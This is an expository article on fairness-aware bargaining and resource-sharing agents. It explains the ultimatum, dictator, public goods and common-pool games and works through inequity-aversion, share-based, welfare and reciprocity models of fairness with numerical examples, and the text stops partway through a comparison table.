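# Fairness-aware agents in negotiation and resource sharing: the case for them, the models of fairness they could use, and the games that test them

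## Why bargaining and resource-sharing agents might need fairness

A fairness-aware agent is a computer program or robot that bargains or divides resources, taking into account how fairly an outcome or procedure treats the parties. Computer scientists took the idea from behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make economic choices. Experiments in that field had shown that people turn down money when they think it is divided unfairly.

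The standard illustration is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play once and cannot talk beforehand. An agent that maximises its own payoff, and assumes the responder does too, will offer a cent, expecting the responder to prefer a cent to nothing. A human responder will usually refuse, leaving the agent with nothing.

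### The terms and the five games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) adopts a definition of an agent as anything that can act flexibly and on its own in some environment to meet its objectives, so people count as agents too. A payoff is what a player receives. Utility is a number that represents how a player ranks the outcomes. For a purely self-interested player, utility equals payoff. The "selfish prediction" for a game is what happens when every player is purely self-interested and knows that the others are.

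A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Neither definition involves fairness. In the ultimatum game, every accepted division of the full sum is Pareto-optimal, including one that leaves the responder a cent.

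The selfish prediction for the ultimatum game comes from working backwards. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest one. De Jong and colleagues call this the Nash equilibrium of the game, though it is not the only one. If the proposer offers half and the responder would refuse anything less, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually set this equilibrium aside because the threat to refuse is not credible, since a self-interested responder would accept a low offer once it was made.

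The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the veto. One player divides a sum and the other has no say, so a self-interested divider keeps everything. Comparing the two games is useful because generosity in the dictator game cannot come from fear of refusal.

In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of a sum at the same time. Each gets what they claimed if the claims total no more than the sum, and otherwise both get nothing. Self-interest alone doesn't determine the outcome, because any pair of claims that adds up to the whole sum is an equilibrium, whether the split is 90/10 or 50/50. Both players claiming everything is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by asking for less. The players have to settle on the same division without talking, and an even split is an obvious candidate.

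In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies, usually by three, and divides equally among all the players. If four players start with $10 each, the fund is tripled, and everyone pays in everything, each ends with $30. If one pays nothing while the others pay in everything, that player ends with $32.50 and the other three with $22.50 each. Each dollar paid in returns only 75 cents to the person who paid it, so a self-interested player pays nothing, and four such players end with their original $10 each. This prediction holds whenever the number of players exceeds the multiplier.

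In the fifth game, players share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery. Each player decides how much to take, and the remaining stock regrows. Players keep all of their own catch but bear only part of the loss to the stock, so self-interested players who consider only the current round take too much and may destroy it.

### The argument for fairness-awareness

The case that de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck made in 2008 has four premises:

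1. Agents work with people or in place of them.
2. People are not purely self-interested, and they care strongly about receiving a fair share.
3. Designers typically build agents on the assumption that everyone is self-interested, so the agents misjudge what people will accept and do.
4. An agent that misjudges people in this way may miss the goal its designers gave it.

They conclude that developers should make many agents explicitly aware of fairness. Their wording is cautious throughout, and they say only that systems without this awareness "might not reach their intended goals".

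The first premise is easier to defend now than in 2008, when the examples were online auctions, air traffic scheduling and warehouse robots. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes a consumer agent that offered to phone an internet provider to lower the bill. However, only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*.

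Whether a bargaining agent needs fairness depends partly on its goal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) holds that bargaining agents should be judged on fairness, perceived satisfaction and trustworthiness as well as on their scores. If those are among the goals, an agent that ignores fairness will miss them almost by definition. If the goal is the largest total gain from trade, fairness can get in the way. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which human traders kept to fairness norms that limited the total surplus, though it notes that these norms may help maintain cooperation and signal trustworthiness. An agent that copied those traders would be more familiar to them but might leave everyone with less.

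A companion paper, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck's *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (2008), adds as a separate reason that in some interactions the individually rational strategy does badly whoever the other players are. Its example is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers separately report the value of lost luggage, up to $100. Both receive the lower figure, with $2 added for the traveller who reported it and $2 deducted for the other. Each traveller does better by reporting a dollar less than they expect the other to report, and this reasoning drives both down to $2. People commonly report sums near the maximum and collect $90 or more. The example shows that self-interested reasoning can lose people money. It is weaker evidence about fairness, since a traveller who reports $98 may not have followed the reasoning to its end.

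De Jong's summary of his doctoral thesis, *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), gives two reasons why selfish behaviour can fail. Other agents may resent it and reject the offender, as in the ultimatum game, or the problem itself may require cooperation, as in the public goods game.

### Three senses of "fairness-aware"

The conclusion that agents should be "aware" of fairness can mean different things. An agent can *predict* what other people will consider fair and use the prediction for any purpose. It can have fairness *preferences* of its own, so that it will give up some payoff for a fairer result. Or it can follow a *rule* of fair division, such as equal shares, regardless of what anyone wants.

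The four premises support prediction and nothing more. Consider an agent that cares only about its own payoff but knows that people refuse low offers. If it offers s out of a sum R, and a responder accepts that offer with probability p(s), its expected payoff is

(R − s) × p(s).

Suppose, for illustration, that people's acceptance thresholds (the smallest share each will take) are spread evenly between zero and half the sum. With R = 100, an offer of 1 succeeds 2% of the time and earns the proposer about 2 on average. An offer of 30 succeeds 60% of the time and earns an average of 42, an offer of 40 earns 48, and an offer of 50, which everybody accepts, earns 50. The selfish agent therefore proposes an even split, and an observer who saw only its offers could not distinguish it from an agent that values equality.

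De Jong and colleagues make the same point in the companion paper, where they describe a proposer who "would like to keep everything to himself" but must leave the responder enough to prevent a refusal. In their simulation, the proposer left that amount, but kept all 100 units when the responder could no longer reject the offer. Recent work on language models often aims at this kind of awareness. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) treats the agent as a delegate entrusted with the preferences of a principal (the person or organisation it acts for). It trains the agent in "social reasoning", which means working out another party's hidden preferences, incentives and likely behaviour to choose effective moves. This definition does not require the agent to care how the other party fares.

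Giving an agent a preference for fairness makes a difference mainly where nobody can punish unfairness, as in the dictator game. The case for doing so therefore also depends on the principal, or the people affected, wanting fair treatment even when the agent would lose nothing by being unfair. This is plausible for many principals, since a person who would not cheat a neighbour probably does not want an agent to do it either. But experiments on what people accept from opponents do not establish what people want from their delegates.

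A second argument for fairness concerns the responder. If proposers know that a responder will take any positive offer, they will make the smallest one. A responder that would refuse low offers can get more, provided that proposers know or learn this. In a simulation of mixed populations, *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) found that artificial receivers spread fairness more effectively than artificial proposers did, which is consistent with the idea that the power to refuse is a major reason fairness spreads. However, a fixed threshold that the designer sets in advance would work just as well, so this argument supports a firm commitment to refuse low offers but not necessarily a preference for fairness.

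The case for a rule of fair division assumes that the parties, or someone with authority over them, have reason to accept one rule and can see that the agent applies it. An agent that allocates computing time among departments might have a mandate to impose equal shares, but an agent haggling for a single buyer has no mandate to impose them on the seller. Somebody must still choose the rule, and different rules can favour different divisions. Suppose one division gives two parties 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 5. A utilitarian rule, which maximises the average payoff, selects the first, while an egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest payoff, selects the second. De Jong and colleagues propose adding a measure of fairness based on experiments with people. This would tie the rule to human judgement, including anything local or inconsistent in that judgement.

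Some researchers argue for built-in fairness rules on engineering grounds. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training signals alone cannot reliably make agents bargain fairly, so a separate mechanism has to enforce the constraints while the agent is running. The evidence it cites is mixed. In one earlier system, training for reward destroyed the balance between the two sides, but in another a suitable training curriculum restored near-equal outcomes, and in a third, market selection led agents to equitable splits. These results show that training is unreliable, which is a good reason to want a check on it, but they do not show that only a built-in rule can work.

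### Why a shared stock is different

When two parties divide $10, the sum is fixed, they decide once, and either can veto the split. A shared resource usually has many users who draw on it repeatedly, and no user can cancel what another has taken. The total they can take also depends on how much they leave.

A model in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the mechanics concrete (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots). There are n users and a stock S that can never exceed a capacity k. Its equations amount to this: in each round a restrained user takes S/(2n) and an unrestrained user takes twice as much. If c users show restraint, the stock left after the harvest is

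S′ = S × c/(2n),

and it then regrows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), or to k if that is smaller.

Four users share a stock that starts at its full capacity, k. If all four show restraint, each takes k/8 a round and the remaining half regrows to k, so they can continue indefinitely. If one user takes double, that user gets k/4 in the first round, but the stock shrinks over time towards 4k/9. A double share is then only k/9, less than the k/8 that user would get if everyone showed restraint. If two users take double, the stock shrinks by at least a quarter every round and dwindles away. If all four do, they use up the stock in the first round and it cannot regrow.

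In that last case, everyone took the same amount. An equal split is enough when two people divide a fixed sum, but users of a fishery can take equal shares and still wipe out the fish. An agent for such settings needs a limit on the total taken as well as a standard for fair shares.

Prediction also helps less in resource sharing, because a selfish agent that expects the others to overuse the stock has a reason to take more while it lasts. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that deal with one another across organisations, notes that if one organisation's agents hold back, others will soon extract more than it does. The resource can also be artificial. One of the paper's examples is a pool of prepaid credits for a software service, which a team of agents shares and which refills every day. Overusing the pool sets the team back a day, whereas a fishery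 may not recover at all. Where users can agree on quotas and enforce them, the case for rules is therefore stronger in resource sharing than in bargaining.

Tests with language models suggest that agents can deplete a shared resource, but that the risk depends on the set-up. In the best-known test, a simulation called GovSim, most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, according to a summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a $120 pool for up to 12 rounds, and the pool counted as collapsed if it fell to $12. Agents with equal power kept the pool near capacity, but collapse came earlier and more often as power became more unequal, so the distribution of decision-making power may matter as much as agents' preferences about the shares.

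### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory can define fairness exactly and derive what an agent with given preferences, or under a given rule, would do, but it cannot show that people behave that way. That requires laboratory experiments with people, which test whether they care about fair shares and supply the data an agent would use to predict their behavior. Experiments that pair people with machines are also needed, because a person who refuses a low offer from another person may react differently to the same offer from a program.

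Simulations of learning agents are mostly relevant to the other two senses. An experimenter can give agents a preference or a rule and observe them over thousands of rounds, but the results depend on the chosen payoffs and learning methods. Tests of language models in the economic games show how systems already in use behave, but seldom why. A selfish forecast of the other player's response can produce an even split, as the calculation above shows, and the model's training data may also have included descriptions of the ultimatum game. The dictator game helps to rule out the forecast as an explanation, and unfamiliar versions of a game make recall less likely.

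Markets where agents make deals come closest to the situation the 2008 argument addressed, in which principals have something to gain or lose. Their results are also the hardest to interpret, because a poor deal may reflect a weak bargainer, a vague instruction or an indifferent principal, and a deal that both sides call fair may still have cost one of them money.

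## Models that compare payoffs

Economists have written formulas that replace a player's payoff with a utility that also depends on what the other players receive. The selfish agent in the calculation above could use such a formula to estimate how likely people are to accept each offer, and an agent with fairness preferences of its own could use one to define what it maximises. The three models below consider only how much each player ends up with. Other models cover intentions, needs and entitlements.

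### Inequity aversion

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people refuse unequal splits in two-person bargaining but accept extremely unequal ones in competitive markets, and why contributions to a common fund collapse in some experiments and hold up in others. Their explanation is that some people are selfish, others dislike inequity, and the rules of the game determine which group shapes the result. If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

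Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players j.

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far the player is behind each person who got more, and alpha (α) sets how much that lowers the player's utility. The third does the same for how far the player is ahead of each person who got less, with beta (β) as the weight. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the importance of inequality constant as the group grows. Suppose a player with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5 receives 10 while two others receive 16 and 4. The player loses 3 units of utility for being behind one of them and 1.5 for being ahead of the other, which leaves 5.5.

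Fehr and Schmidt assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, because earlier research had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep beta between 0 and 1. They consider beta = 1 implausible because a person would then throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead by a dollar. They accept that some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative beta, but argue that such people would hardly change the outcomes of the games in their paper. Alpha has no upper limit. A person with alpha = 4 who is behind would give up $1 to make the other person lose $1.25.

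The aversion is self-centred. Players compare themselves with each of the others but do not care about gaps between those others.

### From the formula to an offer

In the ultimatum game, set the sum at 1 and call the responder's share s. If s is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting yields a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and yields 0. The responder therefore accepts when

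s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With alpha = 0.6, this threshold is 0.6/2.2, or 27.3% of the sum. It rises with alpha but never reaches one half. A responder offered half or more always accepts, because they could remove a gap in their favour only by destroying the whole sum.

The proposer's choice depends on beta. Each dollar the proposer gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β to the proposer. If beta is above 0.5, this gain exceeds the dollar lost until the shares are equal, so the proposer offers half. If beta is below 0.5, the proposer offers only the responder's threshold. At exactly 0.5, the proposer is indifferent between all offers from the threshold to half.

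A proposer rarely knows the responder's alpha, but may know how alpha varies in the population. For their calculations, Fehr and Schmidt assumed four types of responder:

| Share of people | Alpha | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Any |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 4 | 44.4% |

A selfish proposer who faces this population and has $100 to divide does best by offering a third, which 90% of responders accept, and earns $60 on average. Offering a quarter earns $45 on average because 40% of responders refuse, and offering four ninths, which everyone accepts, earns $55.56. A proposer with beta = 0.25 would offer four ninths to avoid the risk of refusal.

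The threshold can be extended to more players. De Jong and colleagues consider a game in which players take portions of a sum R one after another and the last player gets the remainder. The worst-paid player, who receives x, is behind the others by R − nx in total, and will accept if

x ≥ αR/(αn + n − 1).

For three players and alpha = 0.6, this comes to 15.8% of the sum, which is less than half of an equal share. In the two-player game, the same person insists on 55% of an equal share.

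### The same formula in other games

In the dictator game only beta matters, since the recipient cannot refuse. The proposer's calculation above applies without the threshold, so the model predicts that a dictator gives half if beta exceeds 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that many dictators in experiments give something in between, contrary to this prediction. The prediction fails because the formula is linear, so closing the last dollar of the gap reduces discomfort as much as closing the first. They suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If, for example, it equals half the square of the gap (with the sum set at 1), a dictator gives a quarter. The drawback of this particular curve is that no dictator would give exactly half, whatever finite weight the discomfort has.

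The model also does not explain why people usually settle on an even split in the Nash demand game. De Jong and colleagues analyse a version in which the players see the split after their claims have succeeded, and either can then reject it and leave both with nothing. If both have alpha = 0.6, each needs at least 27.3% of the sum, so they would accept any full division between 27.3/72.7 and 72.7/27.3. A high beta does not lead them to an even split either, because a player who lowers a claim loses the money without passing it to the other. Since beta is below 1, the smaller gap never makes up for the loss. Two agents with these preferences would need a convention, or some communication, to settle on one division.

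Cooperation in the public goods game depends on both parameters. Let a be what each player gets back per dollar paid into the fund. Suppose k of a player's n − 1 partners pay nothing and the rest pay the same positive amount as the player does. If the player pays in a dollar less, three things change:

- The player gains 1 − a in money, having kept the dollar and lost its return.
- The player falls less far behind the k free riders, which is worth αk/(n − 1).
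- The player moves ahead of the other contributors, which costs β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1).

Contributing is worthwhile as long as the cost is at least as large as the two gains together, which simplifies to

k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

With four players, a = 0.5, alpha = 1 and beta = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. The left-hand side is 0 when there are no free riders, so everyone can go on contributing. A single free rider raises it to 0.33, which ends cooperation.

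The same case can be worked out in dollars. Each player starts with $10. If everyone pays in the full amount, each ends with $20 and there is no inequality. A player who then withdraws gets $25 while the others get $15, but discomfort at being ahead makes the $25 worth only 17.5, so the player stays in. If one partner pays nothing, each contributor gets $15 and the free rider gets $25, and discomfort at being behind makes the $15 worth only 11.7. A contributor who withdraws gets $20, which is worth 15 after allowing for the lead over the two who still pay, so the contributor does better by withdrawing.

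Other values of alpha and beta would not sustain cooperation here. Since alpha is at least as large as beta, the right-hand side can never exceed a/2, or 0.25 in this game, and a single free rider puts the left-hand side above that. If the fund is tripled rather than doubled, as in the earlier example, a group of four can tolerate one free rider, but only if each contributor has a beta of at least 0.75 and an alpha no larger than 2β − 0.75. Even without free riders, the condition allows any contribution level that all players share, including zero, so an agent with these preferences also needs to forecast what the others will contribute.

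Punishment reverses the effect of alpha. Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage in which a player can spend c dollars to take one dollar from somebody else. A strong dislike of being behind makes people stop contributing when they cannot punish, but it also makes their threat to punish believable. One such person can be enough to keep a whole group contributing if a + β is at least 1 and

c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α)].

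In a group of four where taking a dollar costs 20 cents, this requires an alpha above 1.5, but everyone else can be entirely selfish.

Competition can make alpha and beta irrelevant. When several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only the highest, a proposer who loses gets nothing while the responder still gets a large share. Each proposer therefore has a reason to outbid the others. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder gets the whole sum for any permitted values of alpha and beta, so an inequity-averse agent in this market would bid like a selfish one. Inequity aversion changes the result only where the agent has some power to prevent an unequal outcome, as a responder does by refusing an offer and an employee does by working less hard.

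### What an agent must know, and how to find it out

To predict people's choices with this model, an agent needs to know everyone's payoffs, people's alphas and betas (or at least how these are distributed), and whom people compare themselves with. In a laboratory the participants are strangers who got their roles by chance, so Fehr and Schmidt assume that each compares themselves with all the others and regards equal payoffs as fair. The comparison group is harder to identify outside the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt cite research in which workers in non-unionised firms compared their pay only with that of colleagues in the same firm, and other research in which wages in other districts heavily influenced pay talks between teachers and school boards. An agent that assumed the wrong group would misjudge what people find fair even if it had the right alpha.

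An experimenter can calculate alpha from the smallest share s that a person accepts in the ultimatum game by rearranging the threshold formula to α = s/(1 − 2s). Alpha rises steeply as s approaches one half, from 3.7 for a person who insists on 44% to 12 for one who insists on 48%. A small error in measuring a demanding person's threshold can therefore change a group's average alpha considerably, so an agent would do better to store the thresholds rather than the alphas.

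Beta is easier to infer from choices that nobody can veto than from ultimatum offers, which may reflect fear of refusal. Fehr and Schmidt nevertheless based their distribution of beta on ultimatum offers and on what a proposer facing the four types above would offer. In their distribution, 30% of people have a beta of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. They chose both distributions to agree with published ultimatum results, so the percentages are assumptions rather than estimates from individuals.

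Researchers have also started to apply such methods to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cook and colleagues that estimated language models' inequality aversion from their choices. The models' preferences had a recognisable structure in simple allocation games but changed when the task was framed differently.

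### Comparing oneself with the average

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed a model with fewer comparisons in *ERC* (short for equity, reciprocity and competition). In it, people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, which depends on their share of the total. For a given payoff, a player among n players is most content with an equal share, 1/n, and how the others divide the rest makes no difference.

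The share model and inequity aversion can rank the same outcomes differently. For example, three players might receive payoffs of (10, 5, 15) or (10, 10, 10). The first player receives 10 out of 30 either way, so the share model makes that player indifferent. Under the inequity-aversion formula, the first outcome is worth 10 − 2.5(α + β) to that player and the second is worth 10. With α = 1 and β = 0.75, the unequal outcome is worth about 5.6.

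Charness and Rabin tested this difference directly in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). They let 24 people choose between a division that gave each of three players 575 and one that gave the chooser 600 and the others 900 and 300. The chooser's share is a third in both cases, so the share model predicts that everyone takes the extra 25. But 54% chose the equal division. The inequity-aversion model predicts this choice for anyone whose alpha and beta add up to more than a sixth. The sample and the sacrifice were both small, but about half of the group cared about something that the share model leaves out.

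Fehr and Schmidt raise a related objection about punishment. If everyone but one free rider pays into a common fund, each contributor has less than the average. Taking money from anyone else would lower the average, so in the share model, contributors have no reason to punish the free rider rather than each other. In experiments, contributors direct most of their punishment at free riders. Fehr and Schmidt also object that people in the model don't mind very small departures from equality. A dictator who likes money would then always keep slightly more than half, yet some dictators give exactly half.

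The evidence is mixed. In several three-player experiments, people paid little attention to what the third party received. One was an ultimatum game designed by Kagel and Wolfe, for which both models had predicted that the third party's payoff would matter a great deal. Charness and Rabin take this as evidence that refusals have little to do with inequality of either kind. Fehr and Schmidt consider the choice between average and individual comparisons an empirical question, and accept that the average may be the right standard in some situations.

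The share model has the advantage of requiring less information. The agent needs to know its counterpart's payoff, the total and the number of players, but not what each of the others received. In a large pool where individual withdrawals are private, that may be all it can find out. An experimenter can also observe the relevant quantities directly, by recording what share a person keeps as a dictator and what share the same person refuses as a responder. The choice between the models matters mainly in groups, because with two players there is only one other payoff to compare with.

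### The worst-off and the total

Charness and Rabin doubted that people wanted equality at all. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game reduces inequality but also punishes the proposer, so the game cannot separate the two motives. They therefore designed 29 small games, in which 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions. In the simplest games, one person chose between two pairs of payoffs and the other had no say.

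Each pair in the table lists the other person's payoff first. The last column shows what the inequity-aversion formula implies if people have the alphas and betas that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

| Options (other person/chooser) | Chose the second option | Inequity aversion implies |
|---|---|---|
| 400/400 or 750/400 | 69% | At most 30% |
| 400/400 or 750/375 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley | 0% |
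| 300/600 or 700/500 | 33% | 0% |
| 200/700 or 600/600 | 73% | 70% |
| 0/800 or 400/400 | 22% | 40% |
| 800/200 or 0/0 | 0% | 70% |

In the first game, choosers could limit the other person's payoff to the level of their own at no cost, and 31% did so. In the second, about half of the choosers gave up 25 so that the other person, who would end up ahead of them, could get 350 more. In the last, none of the 36 choosers destroyed an 800/200 split, although people often refuse such a split when a proposer offers it.

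Charness and Rabin's alternative is that people want to help everyone, and especially whoever has least. For any number of players, their formula is

Vᵢ = (1 − λ) × xᵢ + λ × [δ × (smallest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of all payoffs)].

Lambda (λ) is the weight a player puts on the common good rather than their own payoff. Within the common good, delta (δ) is the weight on the worst-off player's payoff, and 1 − δ is the weight on the total payoff. When λ = 1, the player gives their own payoff no special weight, and the formula becomes a rule of fair division. This is the egalitarian rule described earlier if δ = 1 and the utilitarian rule if δ = 0.

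In the choice between 400/400 and 750/375, nobody gets less than the chooser under either option. The formula gives the second option a higher value when 350 × λ(1 − δ) exceeds 25, so a small weight on the total is enough. Inequity aversion cannot explain choosing the second option, since the chooser would lose money and also fall behind the other player.

In two other games, people divided money between two others while their own payoff stayed fixed and unknown to them. 54% preferred 750/375, which has the larger total, to 400/400, but only 18% preferred 1200/0 to 400/400. If the chooser is not the worst-off, the first result implies that about half of the people had a delta below 0.93, and the second that about a fifth had a delta below 0.5. So most of these people gave the worst-off player at least as much weight as the total, but many would let that player lose a little so that someone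 else could gain a lot.

To estimate preferences from the two-player games, Charness and Rabin used a simpler formula. The chooser's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and the weight on the other person's payoff is rho (ρ) when the chooser is ahead and sigma (σ) when behind. Inequity aversion is the special case in which rho equals beta and sigma equals minus alpha. They fitted the formula to 903 decisions, allowing for errors that are less likely the more utility they lose. They estimated rho at 0.42 and sigma at −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the inequity-aversion model, the typical person would therefore have a beta of 0.42 and an alpha of about 0.01, whereas the distributions that Fehr and Schmidt assumed have averages of 0.32 for beta and 0.85 for alpha. A single pair of values hides differences between people, but the two beta values are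 fairly close and the two alpha values are far apart.

Charness and Rabin also counted how many choices were consistent with each model. In the two-player games where only one person decided, concern for the worst-off player and the total payoff was consistent with 97% of choices, inequity aversion with 75%, and self-interest with 68%. This count favors flexible models, so they repeated it for the choices where a model permitted only one of the two options. The first model was then consistent with 87%, self-interest with 64%, and inequity aversion with 46%. Charness and Rabin point out that the selection of games affects all these percentages.

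This model fails to predict rejections in the ultimatum game, the game that made inequity aversion popular. Accepting any positive offer raises both the smallest payoff and the total, so a responder with these preferences always accepts. An agent that used the formula to predict people would therefore offer a cent. Charness and Rabin add a term that reduces the weight on a person who has behaved badly, so the formula also models intentions. Without that term, the model suits an agent that allocates resources among people better than one that bargains with them. An allocating agent needs everyone's payoffs, values for lambda and delta, and a decision about whose payoffs to include in the total.

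### Do the parameters carry over?

A model with adjustable parameters is of little use to an agent if every game needs new values. Fehr and Schmidt claimed that their model does not need new values for each game. They matched the parameter distributions to ultimatum game results, then applied the same distributions to other games. The first three rows below show the results. The dictator row follows from the same distribution of beta.

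| Game | What the assumed distribution implies | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| One proposer, five competing responders | 83% of groups contain someone who accepts zero, which drives the offer to zero | By the last round, 71% of responders would accept zero |
| Public goods, no punishment | Under 3% of typical four-player groups can cooperate | 73% paid nothing in the last round |
| Public goods with punishment | 61% of groups can sustain full contributions | About 80% contributed everything |
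| Dictator game | 60% give nothing and 40% give half | In one study, about 20% gave nothing, 60% gave less than half and 20% gave half |

The first three rows are encouraging, because selfishness alone cannot explain the high contributions under punishment and universal fairness cannot explain the low contributions without it. But the comparison is "rather crude", as Fehr and Schmidt say, because it sets the percentage of groups that could cooperate against the percentage of people who did. The 61% also depends on their assumption that the people with the highest alphas have the highest betas. Under punishment, contributing nothing can also be an equilibrium, so they need a further argument that players would settle on the equal and efficient one.

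Matching totals across different groups of people also does not show that any individual is consistent. Fehr and Schmidt therefore proposed estimating each person's parameters in one game and testing them in another. Dannenberg and colleagues did this in 2007, according to de Jong and colleagues. They used modified ultimatum games to classify people as fair or selfish, then formed fair, selfish and mixed pairs to play public goods games with and without punishment. The classification partly explained contributions, most of all in the fair pairs, and beta appeared to matter more than alpha. The theory predicts this, because in it nobody contributes without punishment unless a + β is at least 1.

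The results of Charness and Rabin's simple games support the same conclusion. Beta carried over reasonably well to choices made by people who were ahead. For example, 73% chose 600/600 over 200/700. Alpha did not carry over. Someone who would refuse 20% of the sum in an ultimatum game has an alpha above one third and should also prefer 0/0 to 800/200 when there is no offer to refuse, but nobody chose 0/0.

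Defenders of inequity aversion can reply that the theory needs only a minority of people to be inequity-averse. Charness and Rabin report this argument, with 40% as the required share, and concede that their data are arguably consistent with it. It fits the 31% who held the other person down to 400. It fits the 800/200 choice less well, since 40% of 36 people would be about 14. Defenders can also reply that the 800/200 game is not decisive on its own, because refusals were unusually rare throughout these experiments. Even when the other player had passed up an equal split and so seemed to deserve punishment, only 9% to 12% chose 0/0.

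Fehr and Schmidt made the other reply in their original paper. They discuss an experiment by Blount in which responders accepted lower shares from a random device than from a person, and conclude that alpha may partly reflect a reaction to the proposer's apparent intentions. If so, alpha should stay constant across games in which people deliberately treat each other well or badly, but not when chance sets the terms. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim, because alpha no longer measures only a dislike of unequal payoffs. An agent that has learned alpha from refused offers can use it to predict how people will respond to other offers, but not how they will choose when nobody has made them an offer.

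## Models of intentions and claims, and rules for fair division

Formulas that compare only payoffs leave out the proposer's intentions, which seem to have mattered in Blount's experiment with random offers. They also leave out claims to more than an equal share, such as those based on greater need. An agent could use models of intentions and claims to predict what people will accept, or to form its own fairness preferences. A designer can instead give the agent a rule of fair division, but two agents with different rules may be unable to agree.

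### How to measure kindness

Reciprocity means rewarding conduct seen as kind and punishing conduct seen as unkind, even at a cost. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a model of it from three observations. People give up money to help those who are kind to them, give up money to hurt those who are unkind, and do less of both as the cost rises.

Rabin judges kindness by comparing what a player gives with what that player could have given, taking the other player's expected move as fixed. His "equitable payoff" is halfway between the highest and the lowest payoff that the player could give at a Pareto-optimal outcome. Then

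kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

This ranges from −1 to ½. Rabin sets it to 0 if the player has no influence on what the other gets. Each player's utility is

U = own payoff + k × (1 + m),

where k is how kind the player believes the other is being, and m is the player's own kindness to the other. If k is positive, the player gains utility by being kinder. If k is negative, the player gains by being less kind.

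Kindness is bounded above and below while payoffs can grow without limit, so money outweighs kindness when the stakes are high. Rabin illustrates this with a seller who names a price while the buyer decides the most they will pay. If the trade creates a total gain of V, the highest price that a buyer with these preferences will pay gives the seller 2V/(1 + 2V) of the gain, which is two thirds when V is 1 and 95% when V is 10. Rabin does not say how many dollars a unit of V is worth, so these percentages show only the direction of the effect.

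Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, start instead from the gap between the two players' payoffs, as inequity aversion does. They define

kindness = outcome term × intention factor.

In the ultimatum game, the outcome term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, using the payoffs the responder thinks the proposer expects. It is negative when the responder is behind. The intention factor is 1 if the proposer passed up a reasonable alternative. If there was none, it is ε (epsilon), which differs from person to person. ε measures how much someone minds unequal outcomes that nobody intended, from not at all (0) to as much as intended ones (1).

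An alternative to a low offer is fully reasonable if it would have given the responder more than the low offer did, but not more than the proposer would have kept. If it would have left the proposer with less than the responder, the factor shrinks as the proposer's sacrifice grows. For a proposer who keeps 8 out of 10, the factor is two thirds (or ε, if ε is larger) if the only alternative was to keep 4, and ε if the only alternative was to keep 2.

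### The same 80/20 offer with different alternatives

Falk and Fischbacher based their definition on a survey of 111 students in Zurich. The students imagined that someone was dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and rated the kindness of various offers from −100 to +100. The researchers varied which other offers the divider could have made.

The table shows the students' average ratings of an offer that gives the divider 8 and the student 2, and the kindness of that offer under each model, assuming that the divider expects the other person to accept. Rabin designed his model for games in which both players move at once, so applying his formula here is a simplification.

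| What the divider could have chosen (divider/student) | Rabin | Falk and Fischbacher | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any split from 10/0 to 0/10 | −0.3 | −6 | −71.9 |
| 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8 | −0.5 | −6 | −70.6 |
| 8/2 or 2/8 | −0.5 | −6ε | −47.7 |
| 8/2 only | 0 | −6ε | −31.5 |
| 8/2, 9/1 or 10/0 | +0.5 | −6ε | −9.1 |

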